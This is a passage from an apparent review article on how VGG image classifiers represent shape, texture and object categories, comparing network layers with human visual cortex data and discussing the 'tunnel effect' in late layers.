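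Geirhos and colleagues trained BagNets on ImageNet and also on *Stylized-ImageNet*, in which they had repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Repainting mostly preserves an object's outline but makes its surface useless for identifying its class. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Network | Largest usable patch (pixels) | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
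|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Restricting networks to 33-pixel patches lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 30 points on Stylized-ImageNet. A network can therefore classify most ImageNet photographs without seeing whole shapes, and larger regions become important mainly when the textures are uninformative. High accuracy on ImageNet does not show that a network has learned the shapes of objects, which removes one argument for the shape hypothesis. But VGG-16 has much larger receptive fields than a BagNet and could have learned such shapes anyway.

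A patch 33 pixels wide can also show a definite shape, such as a beak, an eye or a small wheel. BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% on the repainted images, where guessing would give 0.5%, so its patches probably contained useful contours as well as surface patterns. The BagNet results are good evidence that local information is sufficient, but weaker evidence that this information is texture.

### Cats with elephant skin

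Geirhos and colleagues tested VGG-16 with *cue-conflict images*, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which the four ImageNet-trained networks they tested classified correctly. They then combined the photographs with the textures using style transfer, an extension of the Gram-matrix method that is meant to preserve the content of one image while giving it the texture statistics of another.

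This produced 1,280 images, 80 for each of 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on the category they thought they had seen. The instructions favoured neither cue. The researchers mapped the networks' 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories and calculated

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers).

| | Shape (%) | Texture (%) |
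|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

VGG-16 followed texture more often than any of the other networks. The images may have particularly suited VGG's features, because style transfer defines texture by Gram matrices, which VGG-19 captures unusually well. The experiment can't show whether this or a real difference between the networks explains the result.

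The shape bias measure leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own VGG-16 and reported how often it gave each kind of answer. The network gave the shape category for 7.6% of the images and the texture category for 60.1%, so its shape bias was 7.6 ÷ 67.7, or 11.2%. It gave some other category for the remaining third of the images.

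A convolutional network can also learn to prefer shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and it still achieved 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs without further training. The standard ResNet-50's preference for texture must therefore be due in large part to the photographs it was trained on.

### How much texture the test images contain

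In a cue-conflict image, style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) argued that the networks classify by whichever cue is stronger.

They first trained small ResNets on artificial pictures that each combined two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and then tested the networks on conflicting combinations. The networks tended to classify pictures by the feature that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the two features, the networks tended to use the other one instead, whether the features were shapes, textures or colours.

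They then edited the original cue-conflict images and tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them. The last column gives the share of images the network assigned to either the shape or the texture category.

| Change to the images | Shape bias (%) | Either cue recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 |
| Background removed | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Background removed, object at 50% size | 87.7 | 57.1 |
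| Background removed, object at 25% size | 89.1 | 42.7 |

Shrinking an object reduces the texture cue more than the shape cue, because halving its width halves the length of its outline but cuts its surface area to a quarter.

The same network went from mostly following texture to mostly following shape with the same weights. A shape bias of 17.2% therefore can't be a fixed property of VGG-16. But 66.3% is no closer to a true value for ResNet-50, because removing the background also gives the object a clean outline, which strengthens the shape cue. People still chose shape 95.9% of the time on the unedited images, so the excess of texture doesn't by itself explain why networks and people differ.

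Later work confirmed that the background matters. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that shape bias rose substantially and consistently across 86 networks when the texture covered only the object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that shape and texture aren't cleanly separated in the original images, some of which contain ambiguous shapes or textures.

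### Shape information that the output doesn't reflect

A network could also represent shape in its inner layers but make little use of it. Hermann and colleagues looked for this in an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using linear probes on cue-conflict images. They trained one set of probes to predict the shape category and another to predict the texture category. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

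In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%). In ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, they identified texture more accurately, at 80.9%, but shape still reached 66.2%. Both networks favoured texture in their own classifications. The shape probes became less accurate in AlexNet's fully connected layers and after the step in ResNet-50 that averages each feature map over all positions.

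Hermann and colleagues didn't run these probes on VGG. VGG has fully connected layers like AlexNet's, so it might lose shape information at the same stage. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions are consistent with that, since fc7 responded almost identically to a bird and to a jumble of bird parts. But AlexNet had the highest shape bias of the four networks in the cue-conflict experiment, so its results are weak evidence of how much shape information VGG-16's convolutional layers contain.

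The same researchers traced some of the preference for texture to how training images are cropped. A common procedure trains networks on random crops that cover 8% to 100% of a photograph. A small crop can remove most of an object's outline but still show much of its surface. The researchers compared networks trained on random crops with networks trained on central crops.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops (%) | Shape bias, central crops (%) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy, random → central (%) |
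|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 → 50.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 → 70.7 |
| VGG-16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 → 62.5 |

Central crops increased the shape bias of all three, but VGG-16 gained the least and lost the most accuracy. ResNet-50's shape bias rose much more than with central crops, to 62.2%, when training used altered colours, blur, noise and less extreme crops and ran for longer, but its top-1 accuracy fell to 71.1%.

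Hermann and colleagues also trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on large letters made of small letters, such as an H built from many copies of S. Both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. ImageNet's labels mostly don't require networks to learn large-scale shape, but these networks can learn it when the labels do.

### Removing one cue at a time

Cue-conflict images show whether a network classifies by shape or texture when the two disagree, but in ordinary photographs they agree. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy networks lose when one cue is weakened and the others stay roughly the same.

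They also objected that the supposed texture cue in the original experiment often included colours and pieces of contour. Another objection was that participants chose their answers from icons showing the categories' silhouettes, which could have encouraged them to answer by shape.

The new experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. The researchers cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the altered images. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

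| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed surfaces | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

VGG wasn't among the 12 networks. The ResNet-50 with basic training is probably the nearest substitute, since the released VGG networks also predate the newer training methods. This ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed but only 28% when the small tiles were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn and stone walls.

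This is stronger evidence against the "texture" part of the texture hypothesis than against the "local" part. A tile in the 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of the 33-pixel patches in the shuffled image would fit within a single tile. With the 3 × 3 grid, more than 40% would fit, and ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. A network that relied on patches about the size of BagNet-33's could show the same pattern. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to call the contents of such a patch a texture or a small shape.

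Shuffling could have lowered accuracy more than smoothing simply because it was the more drastic change. By Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others, and that the tile borders add new edges. They also counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the highest-scoring category instead, ResNet-50 did somewhat better under the 6 × 6 shuffle, at 36%, but the overall pattern was the same.

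Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the strength of the two changes. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated

J = spread between categories ÷ spread within categories.

They measured damage as 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(original images), so an alteration that reduces J from 2 to 1.5 does 0.25 damage. They compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which disrupts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, so the ranking reversed and texture again seemed to matter more.

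The correction is reasonable, but it depends on the hand-designed features, which may not capture the information that a network uses. Jiang and colleagues also altered the images differently. Warping bends contours without cutting them, so it may spare many of the local shapes that a 6 × 6 shuffle destroys. Blur weakens fine contours along with surface patterns, so it would also impair a network that relied on small, sharp shapes. The two papers therefore don't directly contradict each other about local shape, and a network could produce either result without recognising the outline of a whole object.

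### Network textures and human textures

Even if VGG's late layers collect textures, these need not be what people would call textures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) compared the networks' groupings of textures with people's, using 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as striped, bumpy and woven. They computed Gram matrices for the photographs at five depths in 12 ImageNet-trained networks, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, and grouped photographs with similar matrices into 47 clusters.

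To score the clusters, they measured how much knowing a photograph's cluster reduced the uncertainty about its human label. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The score generally rose with depth, but the best was only about 2.7 bits. Gram matrices evidently contain enough information to imitate a texture, but clustering them doesn't group textures as people do. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, since "striped" covers both a zebra and a shirt, which differ in colour and many other features that a Gram matrix records.

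*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers and 51 people. Each person saw three greyscale textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. The textures came from real photographs or from one of three synthesis methods, including the one based on VGG-19's Gram matrices. People struggled to distinguish the photographs from the two more realistic kinds of synthetic texture. The transformers' representations of these textures were also closely related. The transformers' similarity scores correlated significantly with human accuracy, but VGG-19's did not.

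That result is possible even though the synthesis method made some of the textures match their originals in VGG-19's own Gram matrices, because images with matching Gram matrices can still produce very different responses at individual positions. The researchers averaged the transformers' responses over positions but don't describe doing so for VGG-19. If they compared VGG-19's responses position by position, a rearranged texture would look unrelated to its original however well VGG-19 represented its surface. The correlation also rests on only six pairs of texture types. The finding is therefore weak evidence against human-like texture features in VGG-19, although the clustering study found a mismatch even after removing position information.

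### From parts to whole objects

The usual account of this step contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that late layers combine evidence from several parts, and the second is that their responses depend on how those parts are arranged. A car unit that only added up the responses of units for windows, wheels and bonnets would respond just as strongly to a car cut into pieces and reassembled at random. A unit that also required windows to be above wheels would respond less strongly to the scrambled car, so it would represent something of a car's shape.

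VGG-16 and VGG-19 provide more evidence that deep layers detect object parts than that they detect how those parts are arranged. Groups of units in block 5 respond to object parts, though weakly, and a classifier using pool5 features can identify objects almost as well without information about how the 49 positions were arranged. Single units could still be sensitive to arrangement within their receptive fields, as the InceptionV1 car detector is. In VGG, the clearest published combinations of concepts join a part to its surroundings, such as a wheel to a road, rather than to other parts of the same object.

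High accuracy on shuffled images can't rule out knowledge of whole shapes. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the 3 × 3 tiles changed places, more than any of the networks did, even though they know what a whole cat looks like. They can recognise a cat from its head alone. A test for VGG-16 would have to record single units in block 5 and compare their responses to an intact object and to the same object with its parts rearranged inside the receptive field. Until someone does this, the view that best fits the evidence is that VGG's late layers gather parts, small shapes and textures that indicate a class, with only loose requirements on how they fit together.

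## Comparison with the human visual system

Supporters of the edges-to-objects account often cite the visual cortex, which seems to process images in a similar order. Many studies report that early network layers resemble early visual areas and late layers resemble later ones.

### From edges to objects in the cortex

The *ventral stream* is the route through the visual cortex that handles object recognition. It runs from V1, at the back of the brain, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal (IT) cortex. *Seeing it all* (Eickenberg, Gramfort and colleagues, 2016) summarises what animal recordings have shown about it. V1 neurons respond to edges with a particular position and orientation, and some V2 neurons respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. V4 neurons respond to more complex shapes and to colour, among other things. IT neurons can be selective for object parts, whole objects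 or faces.

A match with the brain supports the account of the network only if the evidence about the brain doesn't itself come from networks. *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2014) took it as known that deeper layers respond to more complex features, and inferred from the match that later brain areas do too. Citing this result as evidence about the network would therefore be circular. Most of the recordings from single neurons avoid this problem because they are older than these networks.

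### Predicting brain responses from a layer

Studies of people mostly use functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It gives one reading per *voxel*, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. To compare a voxel with a layer, researchers show someone photographs, run the same photographs through the network, and fit

ŷ = w·x + b,

where x is the list of the layer's responses to a photograph and ŷ is the predicted response of the voxel. Because a layer has far more responses than there are photographs, they choose the weights that minimise

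Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the measured response and the second term penalises large weights. They then test the predictions on new photographs and find the layer that predicts the voxel best.

Güçlü and van Gerven used recordings of one person who viewed 1,750 greyscale photographs for training and 120 for testing. Their network was CNN-S, one of the eight-layer networks by Chatfield and colleagues, trained on ImageNet. Eickenberg and colleagues used OverFeat, which has six convolutional and three fully connected layers. They analysed the same recordings, along with those of a second person from the same dataset, and also recordings of one person watching films. In the table, LOC is the lateral occipital complex, an object-responsive region near the end of the ventral stream. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

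| Area | Mean best layer, CNN-S | Prediction accuracy, CNN-S | Best layer for photographs, OverFeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 | 1 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 2 |
| V3 | – | – | 2 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 4 to 5 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 | scores rise strongly with depth |

The layers of both networks correspond to areas of the human visual system in the expected order, and the film data show a similar progression. However, the two photograph studies share a participant, so they are not independent. The correspondence is also weak. A correlation of 0.30 means that the predictions accounted for only about 9% of the variation in a typical V4 or LOC voxel, although some of the remaining variation is measurement noise.

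The best layer for each area is also less certain than the table suggests. In OverFeat, every layer's score for V4 was at least 70% of the maximum. *A finer mapping of convolutional neural network layers to the visual cortex* explains that neighbouring layers are strongly correlated and predict about equally well, so a small difference can determine which one ranks highest. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than any pairing of one layer with one area.

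### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

In the other common method, *representational similarity analysis*, researchers measure how differently a layer responds to the two images in each pair, do the same for a brain area, and compare the two sets of differences. This method requires no fitted weights.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose responses are (1, 2) to a cat on a lawn, (1, 3) to a car on a lawn and (4, 6) to a cat on a sofa. The distance between the responses to the two lawn pictures is √(0² + 1²) = 1, and the distance between the responses to the two cat pictures is √(3² + 4²) = 5. These responses are invented, as are the distances for the two brain areas below.

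| Pair of images | Layer | V1 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on lawn, car on lawn | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Cat on lawn, cat on sofa | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Car on lawn, cat on sofa | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The layer and V1 rank the three pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. The rank correlation between the layer and IT is −0.5, because the two cats are the most similar pair in IT. The method works with any number of units or voxels, since three images always give three distances.

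It also does not show what produced the distances. A layer that detected only the colour green would put the two lawn pictures close together, and so would a brain area that responded only to the texture of grass. The tables for the layer and the brain area could match perfectly even though the two detect different things.

### How VGG-16 and VGG-19 compare with the brain

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used this method to compare 14 networks, including the ImageNet-trained VGG-16 and VGG-19, with human brains. They ran three fMRI experiments with 6, 10 and 6 participants. The pictures showed up to eight kinds of object, such as cats, chairs and faces, and some versions kept only fine or only coarse detail. The last experiment added nine kinds of artificial object. The researchers averaged the responses to ten pictures of each kind, so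 eight kinds gave 28 pairwise distances.

VGG-16 was one of seven networks whose layers matched the order of the visual areas for every set of images. VGG-19, which has only three more layers, was not among them, but with so few participants, the difference between their results could easily be noise.

Layers can follow the order of the visual system without matching it closely. To measure how close the match was, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam divided the correlation between layer and brain by a measure of how well the participants' tables agreed with one another, then squared the result. With a correlation of 0.6 and an agreement of 0.8, for example, the layer would explain (0.6 ÷ 0.8)² = 56% of the variation it could explain.

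For ordinary objects, the share of this variation that VGG-16 captured in V1 to V3 wasn't significantly below 100%, though with only six or ten participants this is weak evidence of a perfect match. In the higher areas, no network captured more than about 60%. The late layers and the higher areas both separated animals from manufactured objects, but they arranged the categories within each group differently. For example, faces and headless bodies were close together in the networks but far apart in the brain.

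VGG-16's match with V1 and V2 fell significantly for artificial objects, although these contain edges like any others. If its early layers matched those areas simply because both detect edges, the match should have carried over. Higher visual areas in the brain grouped artificial objects by both local and overall shape, while the networks relied mainly on local shape, as the shuffled-image experiments would suggest. Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, which makes it prefer shape to texture, didn't make its representations more like the brain's.

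Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, used brain recordings of three people viewing 1,250 ImageNet photographs to predict the responses of units in 29 ImageNet-trained networks, including VGG-16 and VGG-19. For each unit, they found the brain area that predicted it best. They then calculated the rank correlation between the units' layers and the positions of those areas in the visual hierarchy, and averaged it with a similar score for predicting voxels from units.

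In AlexNet and the VGG family, lower visual areas best predicted the early convolutional layers, V3 the late ones, and V4 or higher areas the fully connected layers. This gradual shift gave these networks relatively high scores. AlexNet scored 0.42, compared with 0.14 for ResNet-152 and 0.59 when the researchers predicted one person's brain activity from another's.

The late convolutional layers resemble V3, an area well before the object-selective ones, even though block 5 of a scene-trained VGG-16 has units that match dozens of object classes. This fits poorly with the usual interpretation. The score also tended to be lower in networks that classified ImageNet more accurately (a correlation of −0.73). ResNets score poorly, but Alain and Bengio's probes showed that categories become steadily easier to read with depth in a ResNet-50. A network can therefore build up category information layer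 by layer without closely following the order of the visual areas.

### Receptive fields and the matching order

Neurons in later visual areas have larger receptive fields, as do units in later VGG layers. A layer might therefore resemble V1 only because its units respond to small patches of the image, regardless of what they detect there.

Güçlü and van Gerven made deconvolved pictures of each layer's features and measured the features' complexity by the size of the compressed image files. File size rose with depth, but pictures that cover more of an image generally make larger files, so the increase may partly reflect larger receptive fields rather than greater complexity.

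Nonaka and colleagues tested the effect of spatial reach more directly. They trained versions of a seven-layer network on the same images, with sixth-layer filters ranging from 1 × 1 to 6 × 6. As the filters widened, the layer's best match moved towards higher visual areas, and the score for the whole network rose. Spatial reach therefore affects the match, but each version learned its own weights, so wider filters could also have changed what the layer detected.

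Training contributes something to the match between the networks and the visual system, so receptive fields can't fully explain it. Most of the 29 networks scored lower when their weights were random, even though this leaves the fields' nominal sizes unchanged. With random weights, AlexNet's late layers lost much of their link to the higher visual areas.

A match between a late layer and a high visual area is poor evidence that the layer represents object categories, because late layers also match areas in the dorsal stream, which mainly processes location and space. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* found that the late layers of an eight-layer network matched regions in both the ventral and dorsal streams. Eickenberg and colleagues found that later layers predicted two dorsal areas, V3A and V3B, much better than early layers did.

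Eickenberg and colleagues offer better evidence about content. They held 93 close-ups of faces and pictures of places out of training, then used their model to predict how brain responses to the two kinds of picture would differ. Averaging the predictions from all of OverFeat's layers reproduced the main face and place regions within the scanned area. In a repeat test with a different set of faces and houses, the full model still worked, but noise obscured those regions in the map from the first layer alone. The later layers evidently add information that distinguishes faces from places, though that information could be visual rather than semantic.

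The brain's progression from simple to complex features is also less strict than the comparison assumes. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports that the orientation of a stimulus can be read from activity throughout the macaque ventral stream, including IT. The top layers of deep convolutional networks also contain units that respond to orientation, so simple features can persist to the end of both systems.

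### Running VGG-16 on brain activity

A layer can predict a visual area's responses well without performing the same function. Suppose a voxel's response is ten times an edge signal plus a category signal, and the two signals are independent and have equal variance. A layer that captures only the edge signal explains 100 ÷ 101, or 99%, of the variance in the voxel's response. But the brain could be using the category signal, which accounts for the remaining 1%, to recognise the object.

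Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, therefore proposed a stricter test. If V1 plays the same role as an early layer, V1 activity should be able to replace that layer's responses. They trained a VGG-16 with batch normalisation on 64 × 64 ImageNet images and split it at a chosen layer into g, the part up to that layer, and h, the rest, so that the normal output is h(g(image)). They learned a linear map W from brain activity r to the layer's responses, so that Wr ≈ g(image), and then computed h(Wr) for brain activity recorded in response to new images.

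Sexton and Love used two fMRI datasets, with 1,916 and 1,200 ImageNet photographs, and recordings of V4 and IT neurons in two macaques that viewed 3,200 images. In all three datasets, activity from every visual area worked best when it was fed into one of the later layers, and in the human data this included V1. When they analysed the macaque recordings by ordinary prediction instead, they found the familiar order, in which earlier visual areas match earlier layers and later areas match later layers. The order therefore depends on the kind of correspondence being measured.

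Early layers may have been at a disadvantage because the first layer of this VGG-16 has 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 responses, and a noisy recording can't specify them all accurately. A late layer may need only a rough indication of the category. Sexton and Love replied that a claim of correspondence requires data good enough to support it. They also replaced the brain activity with 1,200 numbers summarising each image's pixels. These worked best in the early layers, so the method can detect an early match, but unlike the brain recordings they contained no measurement noise. The experiment is stronger evidence that prediction doesn't prove a shared role than that V1 works like a late layer.

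Sexton and Love's explanation is that IT sends category information back to earlier areas. In the macaques' overall firing rates, V4 activity initially helped to predict later IT activity, but for the information that could drive VGG-16's output, IT initially helped to predict V4. Functional MRI can't separate these stages because it measures activity over several seconds, as *Representational Content of Oscillatory Brain Activity during Object Recognition* points out. VGG-16 has no feedback connections, so if Sexton and Love are right, V4 and a middle VGG layer work differently even when one predicts the other.

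### VGG layers as measures of perception and meaning

Despite these doubts, some researchers use network layers to measure how similar two pictures are in appearance or meaning. The review *Representational formats of human memory traces* calls convolutional networks "models of choice" for studying how visual features become concepts.

In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, participants saw pictures of everyday objects and later had to distinguish them from similar ones, such as a second harp. The study took its perceptual and semantic features from fc7 in VGG-16, and from the five convolutional layers and the second fully connected layer of AlexNet. It used the distances between the networks' responses to the two pictures to calculate a measure called lossiness, which predicted how easily people told the pictures apart. Deeper layers of AlexNet predicted this better, which the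 study interpreted as evidence that semantic abstraction matters more than spatial detail.

That conclusion assumes that a layer's depth determines what kind of content it represents. But both pictures in a pair usually show the same kind of object. Two harps, for example, belong to the same category, so the distance between them in fc7 probably reflects differences in appearance that the layer still preserves. Deeper layers could also predict memory better without representing meaning, because they tolerate small changes in pose, as human vision does.

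The label "spatial detail" is also doubtful. The study kept only 96 numbers from AlexNet's first convolutional layer, apparently one per filter, and between 256 and 4,096 from each deeper layer. This would discard information about where features appear in the image and could favour the deeper layers, as averaging does in linear probes.

The study also used verbal descriptions of the pictures, processed by a separate language-and-image model, as a purely semantic measure. Lossiness based on these descriptions was essentially uncorrelated with lossiness based on the measures the study classed as perceptual, which seem to include AlexNet and VGG-16. This suggests that distances in fc7 shouldn't be used to measure differences in meaning between pictures of the same kind of thing. It doesn't prove that fc7 lacks semantic information, because descriptions of two harps, for example, may be nearly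 identical.

*High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* treated a similar assumption more carefully. Before using AlexNet layers to measure low-level and high-level features, the study checked that the layers matched early and late visual areas in its own participants. This confirms the order of the layers, but not that "low-level" and "high-level" describe what they represent. Applying the invariance test with the two Samoyeds and the white wolf to distances in fc7 would check this directly.

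## At which layer primitives give way to semantics

The layer at which VGG changes from representing visual primitives to semantic content depends on the measurement used. The table compares results for several networks. VGGm-17 has the same 16 convolutional layers as VGG-19 but only one fully connected layer. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Criterion | Network | Training images | Image width (pixels) | Layer indicated |
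|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units match the most kinds of object part | VGG-16 | Places365 | 224 | conv5_1 |
| Single units match the most kinds of whole object | VGG-16 | Places365 | 224 | conv5_3 |
| A probe for the training classes reaches 95% of the final accuracy | VGG-16, VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | conv3_3 |
| A probe for the training classes reaches 95% of the final accuracy | VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 32 | conv3_4 or conv4_1 |
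| A probe for the training classes reaches 95% of the final accuracy | VGGm-17 | ImageNet-100 | 32 | conv5_2 |
| Probes for new classes are most accurate | VGGm-17 | ImageNet-100 | 32 | conv4_1 |
| Probes for new classes are most accurate | VGGm-17 | ImageNet-100 | 224 | conv5_1 |
| The receptive-field rule predicts the first idle layer | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | conv4_1 |
| The receptive-field rule predicts the first idle layer | VGG-16 | any | 224 | none |
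| An image's nearest neighbours settle on the network's answer | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | varies by image; on average no later than conv5_2 |

Some of these studies number the layers instead of naming them. To name those layers in the table, we assumed that the count starts at conv1_1 and includes only convolutional layers.

The layer at which primitives give way to semantics depends on the criterion, the training images and the image size. For VGGm-17 with 32-pixel images, two criteria place the transition five layers apart, at conv4_1 and conv5_2. With the same criterion and 100 classes, increasing the image width from 32 to 224 pixels moves the transition from conv4_1 to conv5_1. VGG-19 and VGGm-17 have the same convolutional layers, but their probes reach 95% of the final accuracy at layer 7 after training on CIFAR-10 and at layer 14 after training on ImageNet-100.

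The unit counts are less decisive than they look, because conv5_1 matched only three more kinds of part than conv5_3. Among the rows, only the rule's prediction for 224-pixel images describes the ImageNet-trained VGG-16 that most people use.

### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that linear probes can reach most of an image classifier's final accuracy long before its last layer. The study trained probes on every layer of VGG networks, ResNets and fully connected networks, using several datasets of 32×32-pixel images. In VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The researchers call the layers up to this point the *extractor* and the later layers the *tunnel*.

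Any rising accuracy curve reaches 95% of its final value somewhere, so that threshold alone doesn't prove that a network has two parts. A stricter threshold is a useful check. In VGG-19, probes reached 98% of the final accuracy at the same layer as 95% on all three image datasets tested. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, they reached 95% at layer 20 and 98% at layer 29. VGG-19's curve therefore has a fairly sharp bend, while the boundary in ResNet-34 depends heavily on the threshold.

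Even so, the remaining few per cent can matter. If a network's final accuracy is 93%, for example, the 95% threshold corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%, so later layers could reduce the error from 12% to 7%. With the 98% threshold, they could reduce it only from about 9% to 7%.

The tunnel also changes how the images are arranged in activation space. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this with the *numerical rank*, the number of directions in which a layer's responses vary more than a thousandth as much as they do in the direction of greatest variation. In VGG-19's tunnel, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Images of the same class moved closer together, and the centres of the classes moved further apart.

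Most of the transition in this network is over by conv3_3 if "semantic" means that a linear probe can decode the category, but much of it happens later, in the tunnel, if the word means that the layer groups images mainly by category. Probe accuracy hardly reflects this later change, because tightening the clusters of already separable classes doesn't make them much more separable.

The tunnel's compression seems to keep information about the training classes and discard much of the rest. Probes trained to recognise classes from other image collections lost accuracy from about the start of the tunnel. The loss was smallest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet.

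The trained network relies on what these layers have learned, even though they contribute little to its accuracy. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network became much less accurate. The task itself doesn't require the extra layers. In the same study, shorter versions of VGG-19 trained from scratch on sets of five CIFAR-10 classes performed about as well as the full network unless they were shorter than its extractor.

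Another experiment tested whether the tunnel is specific to particular classes. VGG-19 was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and its weights were saved after each stage. On the first five classes, the extractor from the first stage scored 92.5% with the second stage's tunnel and 92.0% with its own. The late layers therefore seem to compress whatever classes the extractor has separated, rather than assemble parts into particular objects. But the second tunnel started from the first one's weights, so it may have changed very little.

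### Two definitions of the tunnel

In their follow-up study, Harun and colleagues argued that the tunnel should start where the network begins to lose information about new classes. They trained probes on eight other image collections, including flowers, birds and aircraft, and found the layer with the highest accuracy for each. If this layer comes before the penultimate layer and is more accurate than it, they count it as the start of the tunnel. The two definitions can place the start at different layers of the same network, as these invented probe accuracies show.

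| Probe accuracy (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training classes | 30 | 55 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 83 |
| New classes | 25 | 40 | 48 | 45 | 40 | 36 |

The tunnel starts at layer 5 under Masarczyk and colleagues' definition, because that is the first layer with accuracy above 95% of 83 (about 79). It starts at layer 3 under the later definition, because accuracy on new classes is highest there. Harun and colleagues also measure the tunnel's strength by the share of that accuracy that remains at the penultimate layer. If that is layer 6, the share is 36 ÷ 48, or 75%.

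In VGGm-17 trained on ImageNet-100 at 32 pixels, the tunnel covers layers 9 to 16 by the newer definition but would start at layer 14 by the older one. Between layers 9 and 14, the training classes become easier to distinguish while new classes become harder. These layers are evidently specialising in the training classes, so calling them inactive would be misleading.

With 224-pixel images, the tunnel covered only layers 13 to 16, which is all of block 5. Harun and colleagues also varied other conditions. The table gives the average share of accuracy on new classes retained at the penultimate layer. Each row comes from a different set of experiments, so the rows aren't comparable.

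| Comparison | Accuracy retained (%) |
|---|---|
| Without → with random crops and flips, all architectures | 64.3 → 78.4 |
| VGGm-17 → the shallower VGGm-11 | 69.4 → 89.2 |
| VGGm networks at 32 pixels, with → without the first two pooling layers | 64.9 → 84.4 |

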